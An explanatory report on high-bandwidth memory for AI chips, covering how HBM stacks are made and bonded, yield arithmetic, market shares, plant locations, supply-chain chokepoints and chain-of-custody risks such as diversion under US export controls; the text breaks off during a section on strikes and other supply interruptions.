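# High-bandwidth memory supply chains and the custody of AI hardware shipments

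## What high-bandwidth memory is and what chain of custody means

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory made of several thin silicon dies placed on top of one another, next to a processor in the same package. A die is a piece of circuitry cut from a silicon wafer. Most of the dies hold DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The bottom one, called the base die, connects the memory to the processor. Vertical metal connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs) run through the dies and link them. Memory makers sell, ship and count HBM in finished units called stacks.

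AMD, the American chip designer, developed high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix. The first product to use it, in 2015, was a graphics processor mainly for video games, and data-centre chips followed in 2016. Every major maker of AI chips, including China's Huawei, now uses HBM, and it accounts for half the production cost of an AI chip, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026), a guest commentary on US export policy. Three companies make almost all of it. HBM is small, expensive and scarce enough to be worth stealing or sending to the wrong buyer, so sellers and governments want a record of where it goes, called the chain of custody.

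### Why AI chips wait for data

A language model answers a question in two phases. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps its arithmetic units busy. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers set during training, from memory. It uses each weight only once per token, as Patel and Singh explain in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (2026) estimates that decode takes about two arithmetic operations per byte of weights.

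Two operations is very little. Engineers estimate the effect with the "roofline" rule:

attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × I

P is the chip's peak arithmetic speed, B is its memory bandwidth (how much data the memory can deliver per second), and I is the number of operations the job performs per byte. Suppose a chip has a peak speed of 2,000 trillion operations per second and memory that delivers 8 trillion bytes per second. It needs 250 operations per byte to stay fully busy. Decode performs two operations per byte, so the chip runs at under 1% of its peak.

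Serving many users together helps, because the chip can apply each weight it reads to several answers. But each conversation also has its own key-value cache, a running store of what the model has computed about the text so far, and the chip must reread that cache for every new token. Patel and Singh conclude that this part of the work stays limited by bandwidth however many users share the chip.

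William Wulf and Sally McKee named the mismatch between processor and memory speed the "memory wall" in 1994. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over 20 years, the peak arithmetic speed of server hardware rose 60,000-fold while DRAM bandwidth rose only 100-fold. HBM has slowed this divergence but not stopped it. Patel and Singh find that between Nvidia's A100 and B200 chips, arithmetic speed grew about sevenfold and HBM bandwidth about fourfold.

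More bandwidth does not always mean more speed, though, because on small jobs other delays can keep a fast chip well below its peak bandwidth. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed four Nvidia chips running small models for a single user, as a robot or a car might. The cheap L4 reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while the H100, which has more than ten times the bandwidth, reached 27% of its own.

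### How a wide connection supplies the data

Memory bandwidth is the number of data lines between memory and processor multiplied by the speed of each line. JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the standard for the current generation, HBM4, in April 2025. It provides for 2,048 lines at up to 8 gigabits per second each:

2,048 lines × 8 gigabits per second = 16,384 gigabits per second

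16,384 ÷ 8 bits per byte = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 terabytes per second

The first HBM standard dates from October 2013. *Highlights of the High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Standard* (O'Connor, 2014), a talk by an Nvidia researcher, describes eight channels of 128 lines each, with every line running at 1 to 2 gigabits per second. Together, the 1,024 lines carry 128 to 256 gigabytes per second. HBM4 delivers sixteen times the lower figure because it has twice as many lines and each runs eight times as fast.

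Ordinary memory sits on separate modules and reaches the processor through the circuit board, which has room for relatively few lines. An HBM stack usually shares a silicon interposer with the processor. The interposer is a thin slab with much finer wiring than a circuit board, so it has room for more lines. The short distance between the stack and the processor also saves power (TrendForce, *Breaking the Memory Wall*, 2025).

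*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) compares an HBM4 stack with a standard DDR5 server memory module, both running at 6.4 gigabits per second per line. The stack delivers 1,638 gigabytes per second and the module delivers 51. The whole 32-fold difference comes from width, because the stack has 2,048 lines and the module has 64. The stack draws more power (40 watts against 12), but it moves about ten times as much data per watt.

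This difference affects how quickly a user gets an answer. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. Eight of those stacks could deliver all the weights in about 11 milliseconds, which caps a single user's answer at roughly 90 tokens per second. Eight of the DDR5 modules would need a third of a second, which lowers the cap to about three tokens per second.

HBM has no such advantage in capacity, since the stack in that comparison holds 48 gigabytes and the module holds 64. Patel and Singh calculate that Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, needs a key-value cache of 42.9 gigabytes for a conversation of 128,000 tokens, which would nearly fill a stack by itself. AI chips therefore carry several stacks each, and Nvidia's Rubin generation has eight.

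| Generation | Year introduced | Most memory dies per stack | Largest capacity | Top bandwidth per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 4 | 4 GB | 128 GB/s |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 8 | 8 GB | 256 GB/s |
| HBM2E | 2019 | 12 | 24 GB | 461 GB/s |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 12 | 24 GB | 819 GB/s |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 16 | 48 GB | 1,254 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 16 | 64 GB | 2,048 GB/s |

These are Ma and Patterson's figures with one change. They list 307 gigabytes per second for HBM2's 2016 debut, but the limit in JEDEC's first HBM2 release was 256, and the higher speed came with a later update of the standard.

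Products are already faster than the table shows. Samsung (2026) began mass production of HBM4 in February 2026 at 11.7 gigabits per second per line, which equals 3.0 terabytes per second. Its advertised maximum of 3.3 terabytes per second corresponds to 13 gigabits per second per line. In June 2026, SK Hynix began sending customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, which runs at up to 16 gigabits per second per line by the company's own figures, according to The Next Web's *SK Hynix ships first 12-layer HBM4E samples to AI customers*.

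### The route, and the record that should follow it

A memory maker produces DRAM dies at its plant, stacks them and tests the stack. The stack then goes to a packaging plant, often in another country and run by another company. That plant uses advanced packaging to join several stacks and one or more processor dies into a single AI chip. A server assembler mounts the chips on boards and builds the boards into servers or whole racks. A freight forwarder, a company that arranges transport for goods it does not own, books the trucks and flights and handles the customs papers. Finally, a data centre operator unpacks the servers, installs them and switches them on.

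Sales figures are a poor guide to where this hardware ends up, because Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and the contract manufacturers that build servers, many of them Taiwanese. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual filing for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe.

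A chain of custody is an unbroken record of who held an item, where, and in what condition. The record must identify the item. A server has a serial number, but loose memory stacks may be identified only by a batch number on a sealed tray. The record must also name a holder at every moment, meaning a company or person responsible for the item. The holder need not be the owner, and a freight forwarder usually isn't. Each time the item changes hands, both sides record the handover, with the time and place. The recipient then checks that the goods match the record in number, identity and condition. People tend to skimp on this check, and without it the paperwork can appear to be in order for months even though nobody has opened the box to confirm what is inside.

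A chain of custody is unbroken only if someone can vouch for what happened to the goods at every point. If a pallet spends three days in an unidentified warehouse, careful records afterwards don't repair the gap. The packaging plant builds the stacks into AI chips, so the record has to tie each stack, or at least each batch, to the chips that contain it. It also has to account for scrapped stacks, because a dishonest plant could otherwise write off good stacks as waste and sell them.

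### Four things that can go wrong

Theft is the simplest case, in which someone takes the item without the holder's consent. The item will be missing at the next count, and the holder has good reason to report it. Even a basic record should therefore reveal a theft, provided that someone counts soon enough to narrow down when it happened.

Diversion, by contrast, is the movement of hardware to a place or user that its seller or its licence did not allow. There may be no victim along the route, because every holder may have passed the goods on willingly, with a signature. The licence is usually an export licence, a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer for a stated use, often on conditions. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls and decides on these licences. Diversion can be caught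 only if the custody record continues past the first sale to the actual user and someone with no stake in the deal checks the last entry.

In a substitution, the right number of items arrives, but at least one is not the item in the record. It may be a counterfeit, a cheaper part under a copied label, or a used part sold as new. Counting boxes does not detect this, so the recipient needs each item to have an identity that is hard to copy, such as a secret key inside the chip that the maker can recognise.

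Tampering means that someone alters an item on its way, for example by changing its built-in software or adding a component. The correct item still reaches the correct place, and its serial number will match. Tamper evidence, meaning a seal or design that shows afterwards that someone opened or altered the item, helps detect this, as do tests of the hardware itself.

Real cases can combine these. Someone who diverts a hundred servers may leave a hundred dummies in the warehouse so that an inspector counts the expected number. The warehouse would then pass a check designed only to find missing goods.

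### Why loose stacks and finished chips need separate controls

A loose stack can still go into any processor built for that type of memory, because the interface is standardized. According to O'Connor, the first version of the standard fixed the pattern of contacts on the underside, the electrical signals and the commands, but left the internal design to each maker. Chip designers can therefore use more than one memory supplier, and a diverted stack is useful to any designer who has a compatible processor and access to advanced packaging. JEDEC also allows a single controller, the circuit that manages the memory, to work with both HBM3 and HBM4, which gives some flexibility between generations. Custom stacks may eventually reduce the problem, since they would presumably be harder to use elsewhere. Samsung plans to send out its first samples of HBM built to individual customers' specifications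 in 2027.

Once packaging has joined the memory to a processor, the buyer gets a fixed amount of computing power, and the question becomes where the chip runs and for whom. Suitable hardware can help answer this by sending signed messages about its identity when it is switched on and connected to a network. A loose memory stack in a shipping tray has no power or connection, so it can be tracked only through counts, seals and paperwork. Loose stacks are also harder to study from outside, because far less is public about their custody than about that of finished servers.

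US rules make the same distinction. In December 2024 BIS announced controls on HBM sales to China to slow AI chip production there. According to AI Frontiers, the controls apply to loose stacks but not to memory that is already part of an AI chip. This exemption makes sense when the memory is firmly bonded to one processor, because it is then of little use to the maker of another. But a buyer who mainly wants the stacks could order a simple chip with the memory only lightly attached and remove it after delivery. AI Frontiers wants BIS to warn chipmakers and packaging firms to watch for such orders.

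## How a stack of high-bandwidth memory is made

A 12-layer HBM4 stack contains twelve memory dies and one base die in a block about 13 millimetres long, 11 wide and less than one high. As raw silicon becomes an AI chip, the item to be counted changes from a wafer to a loose die, then to a stack, and then to a chip. Some material fails at each change, so the totals in a custody record won't match unless it includes the scrap.

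SK Hynix described its production steps in August 2026 at Hot Chips, an annual conference on chip design, and Hardwareluxx's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports them in detail. Samsung and Micron, the other two large makers, follow much the same steps until they bond the dies together.

### From wafer to thin die

The memory maker first builds DRAM dies on a blank silicon wafer, much as it would for ordinary memory. An HBM4 die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 gigabytes, according to a TrendForce analyst's talk, *Advancements in HBM Process Technology* (Hsu, 2025). A stack of twelve dies holds 36 gigabytes, and a stack of sixteen holds 48 gigabytes.

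The maker then forms the TSVs by etching deep, narrow holes into the silicon, lining them with insulation and filling them with copper. SK Hynix says HBM4 has more than 20,000 TSVs. A flaw in the insulation can ruin a die, and so can copper that gets into the surrounding silicon.

TSVs carry power as well as data. Delivering enough power is difficult because DRAM uses a lot of it to keep rewriting its contents, and a die near the top of the stack can get it only through the dies below. Partly because of this difficulty, Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, suspect that makers have more trouble with yield (the share of output that works) on the wafer than in stacking. For HBM3E, SK Hynix spread power TSVs around the whole die and used almost six times as many, which cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75%.

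The maker then adds metal wiring and forms tiny solder balls, called microbumps, on the front of the wafer. It glues the wafer face down to a second wafer, the carrier, and grinds away the back until the buried ends of the TSVs show. A standard wafer is 775 micrometres thick. Hsu puts the memory dies in a 16-layer HBM4 stack at 20 to 25 micrometres, so grinding removes about 97% of the silicon. The maker insulates the new back surface, adds a second set of bumps to it and detaches the carrier. Silicon this thin bends and cracks easily, and leftover glue or uneven grinding can also ruin it.

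The top die of each stack is simpler. Nothing sits above it, so it needs no TSVs and has bumps on only one side. It is also much thicker, because it has to withstand later handling.

The maker tests the dies before stacking them because, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *HBM4 Sticks With Microbumps, Postponing Hybrid Bonding*, a single unrecoverable defect can ruin the whole stack. It then cuts the wafer apart, keeps the dies that passed and discards the rest. From this point, the maker needs to know how many good dies came from each wafer, as well as how many wafers there are. Software for tracing every die back to its wafer already exists, mainly to help engineers find the cause of defects.

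### From dies to a finished stack

At SK Hynix, the base dies are still part of their own wafer when stacking begins. A machine picks up memory dies and stacks them on each base die. According to Patel and colleagues, the vertical connections are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine has to position each die to within a few micrometres or better. The company bonds the bumps and fills the gaps between dies with underfill, a resin or film that protects the joints and helps carry heat away. It then tests the stacks, cuts them apart and inspects them.

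A stack can fail here if a die cracks or warps, some bumps do not join, or the underfill leaves an air pocket. The 12-layer version of HBM3 has hundreds of thousands of bumps between its dies, according to SK Hynix, so there are many chances for failure.

The trade calls a finished stack a "known good stacked die". The memory company or its contractor usually does all this work and tests the stack as a unit before shipping it, according to *Five Fun HBM Facts*, an industry newsletter piece by mkwsemiconductors. The stack remains a loose part until someone attaches it to a processor.

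### Three ways to bond the dies

Samsung and Micron use thermo-compression with non-conductive film (TC-NCF). They put a thin insulating film between each pair of dies, then press the upper die down at over 300 °C until the bumps melt and the film fills the gap. The pressure reduces warping in the thin dies. But repeating this for every layer is slow, and the force can damage the bumps. The film also conducts heat poorly.

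SK Hynix used the same method up to HBM2 and dropped it in 2019 for mass reflow with moulded underfill (MR-MUF). It now stacks all the dies, heats them once, below 300 °C, to melt every bump together, and then injects liquid resin into the gaps. TrendForce reports that the resin conducts heat about twice as well as the film. SK Hynix could also fit up to four times as many dummy bumps, which carry no signals but help heat escape. Most of these comparisons come from SK Hynix, though Patel and colleagues agree that its method is faster and runs cooler.

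The weakness of MR-MUF is that the dies can warp, because nothing presses them flat. For its 12-layer HBM3 in 2023, SK Hynix had to make the dies 40% thinner and the gaps 13% narrower than in the 8-layer version. Its solution, Advanced MR-MUF, briefly heats each die as it lands to tack it in place until the final melt. The company then forces in the resin under vacuum with 70 tons of pressure. Sixteen-layer stacks are even harder to make. According to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), SK Hynix vice president Jaesik Lee said at Hot Chips that their gaps are half as wide as in a 12-layer stack, and that the main manufacturing problem is filling them without air pockets while keeping the dies flat.

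Hybrid bonding joins dies without bumps. The maker polishes the faces of two dies, places them together at room temperature and heats them to between 200 and 300 °C. The copper pads sit a few nanometres below the surface, and the heat makes them expand until they meet and fuse. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), this is difficult because the surface may vary by only about 0.2 nanometres, and one speck smaller than a micrometre can hold many pads apart. Output is also limited by the speed of the bonding machines, which place up to about 2,000 dies per hour, enough for 125 sixteen-layer stacks if nothing goes wrong.

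Testing also gets harder because a probe can scratch the pads or leave particles on them, so the maker has to polish the surface again after each test. Pax Wang of the Taiwanese chip manufacturer UMC told Semiconductor Engineering that he expects yield to be the biggest problem.

| | TC-NCF | MR-MUF | Hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Above 300 °C, at every layer | Below 300 °C, with one main melt for the whole stack | Placement at room temperature, then 200–300 °C |
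| Warpage | Pressure holds the dies flat | The main difficulty, eased by tacking each die | Surfaces must be almost perfectly flat |
| Gap between dies | About 5 micrometres at 16 layers | About 5 micrometres at 16 layers | Almost none |
| Used by | Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix | Nobody yet for mass-produced HBM |
| Status in late 2026 | 12-layer HBM4 in production | 12-layer HBM4 in production, 16-layer in customer tests | In development, with HBM5 the likely start |

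Hybrid bonding would help mostly in taller stacks. SK Hynix calculates that in a 20-layer stack it would allow dies up to 24% thicker and cut resistance to heat flow by about 35% compared with MR-MUF. The company has verified a hybrid-bonded 12-die stack but won't disclose the yield (Zafar, in *SK hynix Verifies 12-Die Hybrid Bonded HBM Stack*). Lee ruled the method out for HBM4E, so SK Hynix could use it in HBM5 at the earliest, and the research firm Counterpoint expects full-scale use around 2029 or 2030. Process control and cost could delay the HBM5 date, according to Chiang (2026), in *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing*.

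Some companies are exploring a compromise in which they hybrid-bond dies in pairs and then join the pairs with ordinary microbumps.

### How 55 micrometres kept microbumps in use

The industry had expected 16-layer HBM4 to need hybrid bonding, because the standard up to HBM3E allowed stacks 720 micrometres thick and twelve layers with bumps already nearly filled that height. In March 2024 the trade press reported that JEDEC's members had agreed on 775 micrometres for HBM4 (TechPowerUp, *JEDEC Agrees to Relax HBM4 Package Thickness*, 2024), and the published standard confirmed the figure for both 12 and 16 layers.

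The processor's thickness limits the height of a memory stack. Processor wafers are 775 micrometres thick, so a taller stack would stick up beside the processor. The packaging plant grinds the processor and the stacks down to bare silicon at the same level before anyone can attach a cooling plate.

Hsu's dimensions show how much the extra room mattered. A 16-layer stack has fifteen thin memory dies, one thick top die, a base die and sixteen gaps:

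15 dies × 25 micrometres = 375 micrometres

16 gaps × 5 micrometres = 80 micrometres

That comes to 455 micrometres and leaves 320 for the base die and the top die. Under the old limit, the maker would have had to find another 55 micrometres. If it had taken them all from the gaps, each gap would have shrunk from 5 micrometres to about 1.6, which leaves very little room for solder or resin. (Tom's Hardware gives the dies in SK Hynix's 16-layer stack as around 50 micrometres thick. That can't be right, because fifteen of them would take up 750 micrometres before counting anything else.)

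JEDEC's members may raise the height limit again. ZDNet Korea's *차세대 HBM '두께 완화' 본격화…삼성·SK 본딩 기술 향방은*, published in March 2026, reports talks about 825 to 900 micrometres or more for 20-layer stacks, and by July TrendForce was citing a report of figures up to 1,000. TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), also wants a higher limit because it plans to stack processor dies, which would make the processor thicker too. One industry source told ZDNet Korea that 50 extra micrometres might be enough for 20 layers without hybrid bonding. Memory makers would like to keep using machines they have already paid for, so the forecasts for HBM5 deserve some caution.

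### Why the base die moved to a logic process

Up to HBM3E, SK Hynix made base dies in its own plants. A DRAM process packs in storage cells well but is less suited to the fast circuits a base die needs, and HBM4 doubled the number of data lines those circuits serve. Foundries' logic processes, which are used to make processors, suit these circuits better. TSMC says its base dies run at 0.75 to 0.8 volts, against 1.1 volts for HBM3E, and are up to twice as power-efficient (Tom's Hardware, *HBM undergoes major architectural shakeup*). TrendForce adds that without a foundry, a memory company would have to spend billions on equipment it would use only occasionally.

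The three makers get their HBM4 base dies from different sources. SK Hynix buys them from TSMC, which makes them on a 12-nanometre-class process. Samsung makes its base dies in its own foundry business on a 4-nanometre process. Micron stayed with an in-house die from its plant in Hiroshima, according to Hsu, and will switch to TSMC for HBM4E.

TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Weighs Intel for HBM4E Base Dies* (2026) cites a Korean press estimate that a TSMC base die costs three to four times as much as one of SK Hynix's memory dies. In a 12-layer stack, the base die would then account for a fifth to a quarter of the silicon cost. According to the same press report, SK Hynix is considering the American chipmaker Intel as a second source of base dies. SK Hynix replied that some of the reports were untrue but did not specify which.

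Nvidia, by contrast, reportedly wants a single supplier of base dies for its own custom version of HBM. Every memory maker would have to use a base die made on TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which would reduce the testing Nvidia has to do. Samsung would then have to buy from TSMC, its direct competitor (Hardwareluxx's *Für NVHBM*).

These steps lengthen the custody record. TSMC sends a base die to SK Hynix for stacking, and the die often returns to TSMC in a finished stack for packaging. If the stack fails at SK Hynix, a die that TSMC has recorded as delivered is scrapped there, and the two companies' records match only if someone enters the die in SK Hynix's scrap records.

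### Joining the stacks to a processor

The usual form of advanced packaging for AI chips is TSMC's CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". The packaging plant places the finished stacks and the processor side by side on a silicon interposer, then mounts the assembly on a larger base called the package substrate.

Memory used to go into a computer near the end of assembly. SK Hynix noted at Hot Chips that in this kind of packaging it goes in early, so the stacks have to survive the stress of the later steps (ServeTheHome's *SK hynix HBM Packaging at Hot Chips 2026* (2026)). A stack that passed its maker's final test can therefore still fail inside the chip.

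Such a failure is costly because it is hard to replace one stack after packaging. An Nvidia Rubin chip has eight stacks, which at 12 layers each contain 96 memory dies and eight base dies. If one joint is bad, the plant may have to scrap all of them, along with the processor. The odds multiply across stacks as they do across layers. If each stack has a 99% chance of surviving packaging, all eight survive in 92.3% of chips, and the other 7.7% fail even if nothing goes wrong with the processor or the interposer.

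A chip scrapped for one bad memory stack may still contain seven good ones. Someone with the right tools might be able to remove them, so the packaging plant has to track rejected chips until it destroys them.

A new standard could eventually let more plants do this work. In July 2026 JEDEC released SPHBM4, a variant with a 512-line connection that needs no silicon interposer (Shilov, 2026, *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*). If it is widely adopted, a buyer of loose stacks may no longer need access to a process like CoWoS.

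### The arithmetic of yield

Suppose every die is good and each bond succeeds with probability b. A stack of n memory layers has n bonds, counting the one to the base die, and all of them must hold:

probability that the stack works = b × b × … × b = bⁿ

| Memory layers | b = 0.99 | b = 0.995 | b = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 92.3% | 96.1% | 99.2% |
| 12 | 88.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 92.3% | 98.4% |
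| 20 | 81.8% | 90.5% | 98.0% |

A bond between two dies involves thousands of bumps, so a 1% failure rate per bond requires a far lower failure rate per bump. If a bond had 20,000 bumps and every one had to work, reaching b = 0.99 would mean no more than about one bad bump in two million. The actual requirement is looser because some of the bumps are dummies.

The assumption that every die is good matters just as much. If 1% of the dies that pass the wafer test are bad, each layer works with probability 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. The yield for 12 layers then falls from 88.6% to 78.6%, and for 16 layers from 85.1% to 72.5%. This is why the difficulty of testing dies beforehand is a serious objection to hybrid bonding.

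Taller stacks probably yield less than the formula predicts, because it treats each bond as independent. Patel and colleagues give the example of a slight tilt that is harmless over a few layers but adds up until an upper die no longer sits level. Makers improve with practice, but they needed at least two quarters to reach stable yields with HBM3 and the 8-layer HBM3E, according to TrendForce's analysts in I-Connect007's *HBM3e 12-Hi Faces Yield Learning Curve and Customer Validation Challenges*.

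The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of scrap. A maker that starts 1,000 stacks of 12 layers at b = 0.99 ends up with about 886 good stacks and 114 failures, which contain 1,368 memory dies. An outsider who knows only how many dies went in cannot tell whether the missing 114 stacks failed or were secretly diverted. A stack that fails only at full speed may work at a lower speed, so a reject can still have value to a less demanding buyer.

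### How much wafer, and how long

HBM takes more silicon than ordinary memory for the same storage because TSVs and the circuits around them take up room on the die. Patel and colleagues compare two SK Hynix dies. The ordinary DDR4 die stores 0.296 gigabits per square millimetre, and the HBM3 die stores 0.16. By that measure, HBM needs 1.85 times the area.

Micron's figure is higher. An executive said in May 2026 that HBM uses more than three times as much wafer capacity per bit as conventional DRAM, and that the ratio rises with each generation (Otto (2026), in *Micron*). TrendForce's *Micron Flags HBM4E as Start of Custom HBM Era* (2026) reports that in August another Micron executive put the ratio at three to one for HBM3E and expected nearly four to one by HBM4E. The two comparisons use different products, so they don't match exactly, but losses in testing and stacking presumably explain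 much of the difference. At three to one, a 36-gigabyte stack uses wafer capacity that could have produced 108 gigabytes of conventional DRAM.

There is little public information on production time. According to a press report reposted by Offshore, a Telegram channel, the memory dies take four months to make, before any stacking. The report also describes all three companies committing wafers to HBM4 before Nvidia had placed formal orders, because waiting would have delayed Nvidia's launch.

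If production takes about four months, a plant running at a steady pace holds about a third of a year's output as unfinished wafers, which a count of finished stacks does not include. Where the maker starts production before it has an order, those wafers have no named buyer yet, so nobody can check them against a licence.

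## Who makes the memory and where supply could fail

In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). SK Hynix's lead has shrunk fast from a year earlier, when it had 64% and Samsung had 15%. *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030* (Tom's Hardware, March 2026) reports a share of about 57% for SK Hynix, which matches Counterpoint's number for the end of 2025.

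Shares of all DRAM look quite different:

| Share of revenue | HBM, Q2 2025 | HBM, Q1 2026 | HBM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q2 2026 | All DRAM, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% | 25% | 29% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Micron | 21% | 21% | 18% | 24% | 21% |
| CXMT | – | – | – | 10% | 9% |

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) is China's leading DRAM maker. The last column also uses Counterpoint's data, from The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026).

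Revenue is not volume. Measured in wafers, the three big companies together make 97% of HBM, according to AI Frontiers. Measured in storage, TrendForce expected HBM shipments to pass 30 billion gigabits in 2026. A 36-gigabyte stack holds 288 gigabits, so:

30 billion gigabits ÷ 288 gigabits per stack ≈ 104 million stacks

A complete count would have to cover about 100 million stacks a year, though the true number will differ because makers sell several sizes.

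### How Samsung caught up

At the end of 2025, Samsung could process about 170,000 HBM wafers a month and SK Hynix 160,000 to 170,000, according to a Korean press report that TrendForce cites. Yet SK Hynix earned more than twice as much from HBM as Samsung. Much of the difference came from qualification, the tests a customer runs on a part before buying it in volume. Samsung struggled to get its HBM3E through Nvidia's tests for much of 2025 (Gioino, 2026, *A 45,000-person labor strike at Samsung’s memory chip plants*).

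Samsung took a risk on HBM4 by using a newer DRAM process than its rivals (박, *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*, 2026). Its yield was below 60% when mass production began in February 2026 and had approached 80% by August, according to press reports in TrendForce's *Samsung to Break Ground on KRW 6T Onyang HBM Fab in Sept* (2026). SK Hynix had trouble with the timing of HBM4's data signals, which delayed qualification, pushed full production into the third quarter, and led the company to move some capacity to ordinary DRAM.

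In July, Samsung forecast that its HBM share in the second half of 2026 would match its share of all DRAM, about 38%. Herald Economy reports that Micron has a similar target. Samsung may have exceeded its forecast. The investment firm Bernstein estimates that it overtook SK Hynix in the third quarter, with HBM revenue of $8.7 billion against $7.6 billion (권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The Swiss bank UBS expects Samsung to lead narrowly in 2027, with 41% of bits shipped against 39% for SK Hynix.

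Bernstein's method shows how much an outsider can learn about HBM shipments. South Korea publishes export statistics by region. Samsung packages its stacks in South Chungcheong Province, while SK Hynix produces in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi, so Bernstein could separate the two companies. The statistics also show that 22% of September's HBM exports went to Malaysia, and Bernstein thinks SK Hynix shipped much of that. But they give only the value and weight of exports, not the number of stacks. Samsung's September exports were worth about four times as much per kilogram as SK Hynix's, and Samsung certainly doesn't charge four times the price. To estimate the number of stacks from these figures, one would have to guess the mix of products.

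### Where the plants are

Some of these plants make DRAM wafers and others stack the dies. The dates are company plans. The SK Hynix dates come from TrendForce, HotHardware's *SK Hynix Accelerates New Fab Timeline As AI Memory Demand Surges* and The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). The Samsung dates come from TrendForce, Tom's Hardware and DIGITIMES's *Samsung fast-tracks Pyeongtaek fabs to turn HBM4 edge into AI memory scale*. The Micron dates come from TrendForce, Tom's Hardware and Herald Economy's *World's third-largest memory chip maker reports fiscal Q3 2026 earnings*.

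| Company | Town | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | Icheon, South Korea | HBM packaging | Running |
| SK Hynix | Cheongju, South Korea | Wafers and HBM packaging | M15X wafer plant running since early 2026; P&T7 packaging plant due at the end of 2027 |
| SK Hynix | Yongin, South Korea | Wafers | First cleanroom due in February 2027 |
| SK Hynix | West Lafayette, Indiana | HBM packaging | Volume output due in the third quarter of 2029 |
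| Samsung | Pyeongtaek, South Korea | Wafers | P4 due to run fully by the end of 2026; P5 due from 2028, complete in 2030 |
| Samsung | Hwaseong, South Korea | Wafers | Running and expanding |
| Samsung | Onyang, South Korea | HBM | New plant, with building work planned from September 2026 |
| Micron | Taoyuan, Taiwan | Wafers | Running |
| Micron | Tongluo, Taiwan | New production site | First shipments due in mid-2027 |
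| Micron | Hiroshima, Japan | Wafers and base dies | Running; new HBM plant due in 2028 |
| Micron | Singapore | HBM packaging | Due in the first half of 2027 |
| Micron | Boise, Idaho | Wafers, later HBM packaging | First wafers due in mid-2027, second plant in late 2028 |

All the South Korean sites are within about 100 kilometres of one another. SK Hynix and Samsung together hold 83% of the HBM market (Gray, in *Korea’s Stock Market Crashed $1 Trillion*), and nearly all of their HBM will come from this area until the Indiana site opens.

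### Suppliers behind the memory makers

The memory makers depend on other companies for machines and materials, some of which have very few suppliers. Replacement times are hard to estimate because a new machine or material has to pass the memory maker's tests and often the chip customer's too, so the times below are rough inferences.

Bonding machines have the most suppliers. Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitech of South Korea, ASMPT of Singapore and Samsung's subsidiary SEMES all make machines that press dies together with heat. A memory maker that lost one supplier could probably switch within months, though it would have to tune the process again. Hybrid bonding would leave fewer suppliers to choose from, since the Dutch company Besi leads that market. Advantest of Japan and Teradyne of the United States make most memory testers. If either failed, the other would need time to expand,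 and the memory makers would have to rewrite their test programs.

Underfill is cheap, but it may be the weakest point in the supply chain. SK Hynix's moulding resin has come from Namics, and the film used in the rival method has come largely from Resonac. Both companies are Japanese. The material determines how a stack warps and sheds heat, so switching to a substitute could require requalifying the whole product. Samsung's experience with HBM3E suggests that requalification can take most of a year if it goes badly.

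Only three companies make HBM4 base dies, and once Micron switches to TSMC, two of the three memory makers will rely on the same foundry. A customer that changes foundries has to redesign the die for the new foundry's process, which probably takes a year or more. That delay may explain SK Hynix's reported early interest in Intel.

TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging of AI chips. ASE of Taiwan, Amkor of the United States, Samsung and Intel offer alternatives, but a chip designed for one company's packaging needs at least some redesign for another's. A long stoppage at TSMC would therefore leave finished memory stacks in storage, where somebody would have to guard and count them.

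### Strikes, fires and a gas shortage

The clearest recent measurement of an interruption comes from Samsung, where more than 40,000 workers walked out for a day in April 2026. The union, which has an interest in making the strike look effective, said overnight-shift output fell by 18% for memory and 58% for the foundry business, according to SamMobile (2026). If the shift lasted eight hours, the memory loss equals about an hour and a half of normal production. The foundry loss may also affect the supply of high-bandwidth memory, because Samsung's foundry makes the base dies for its HBM4.

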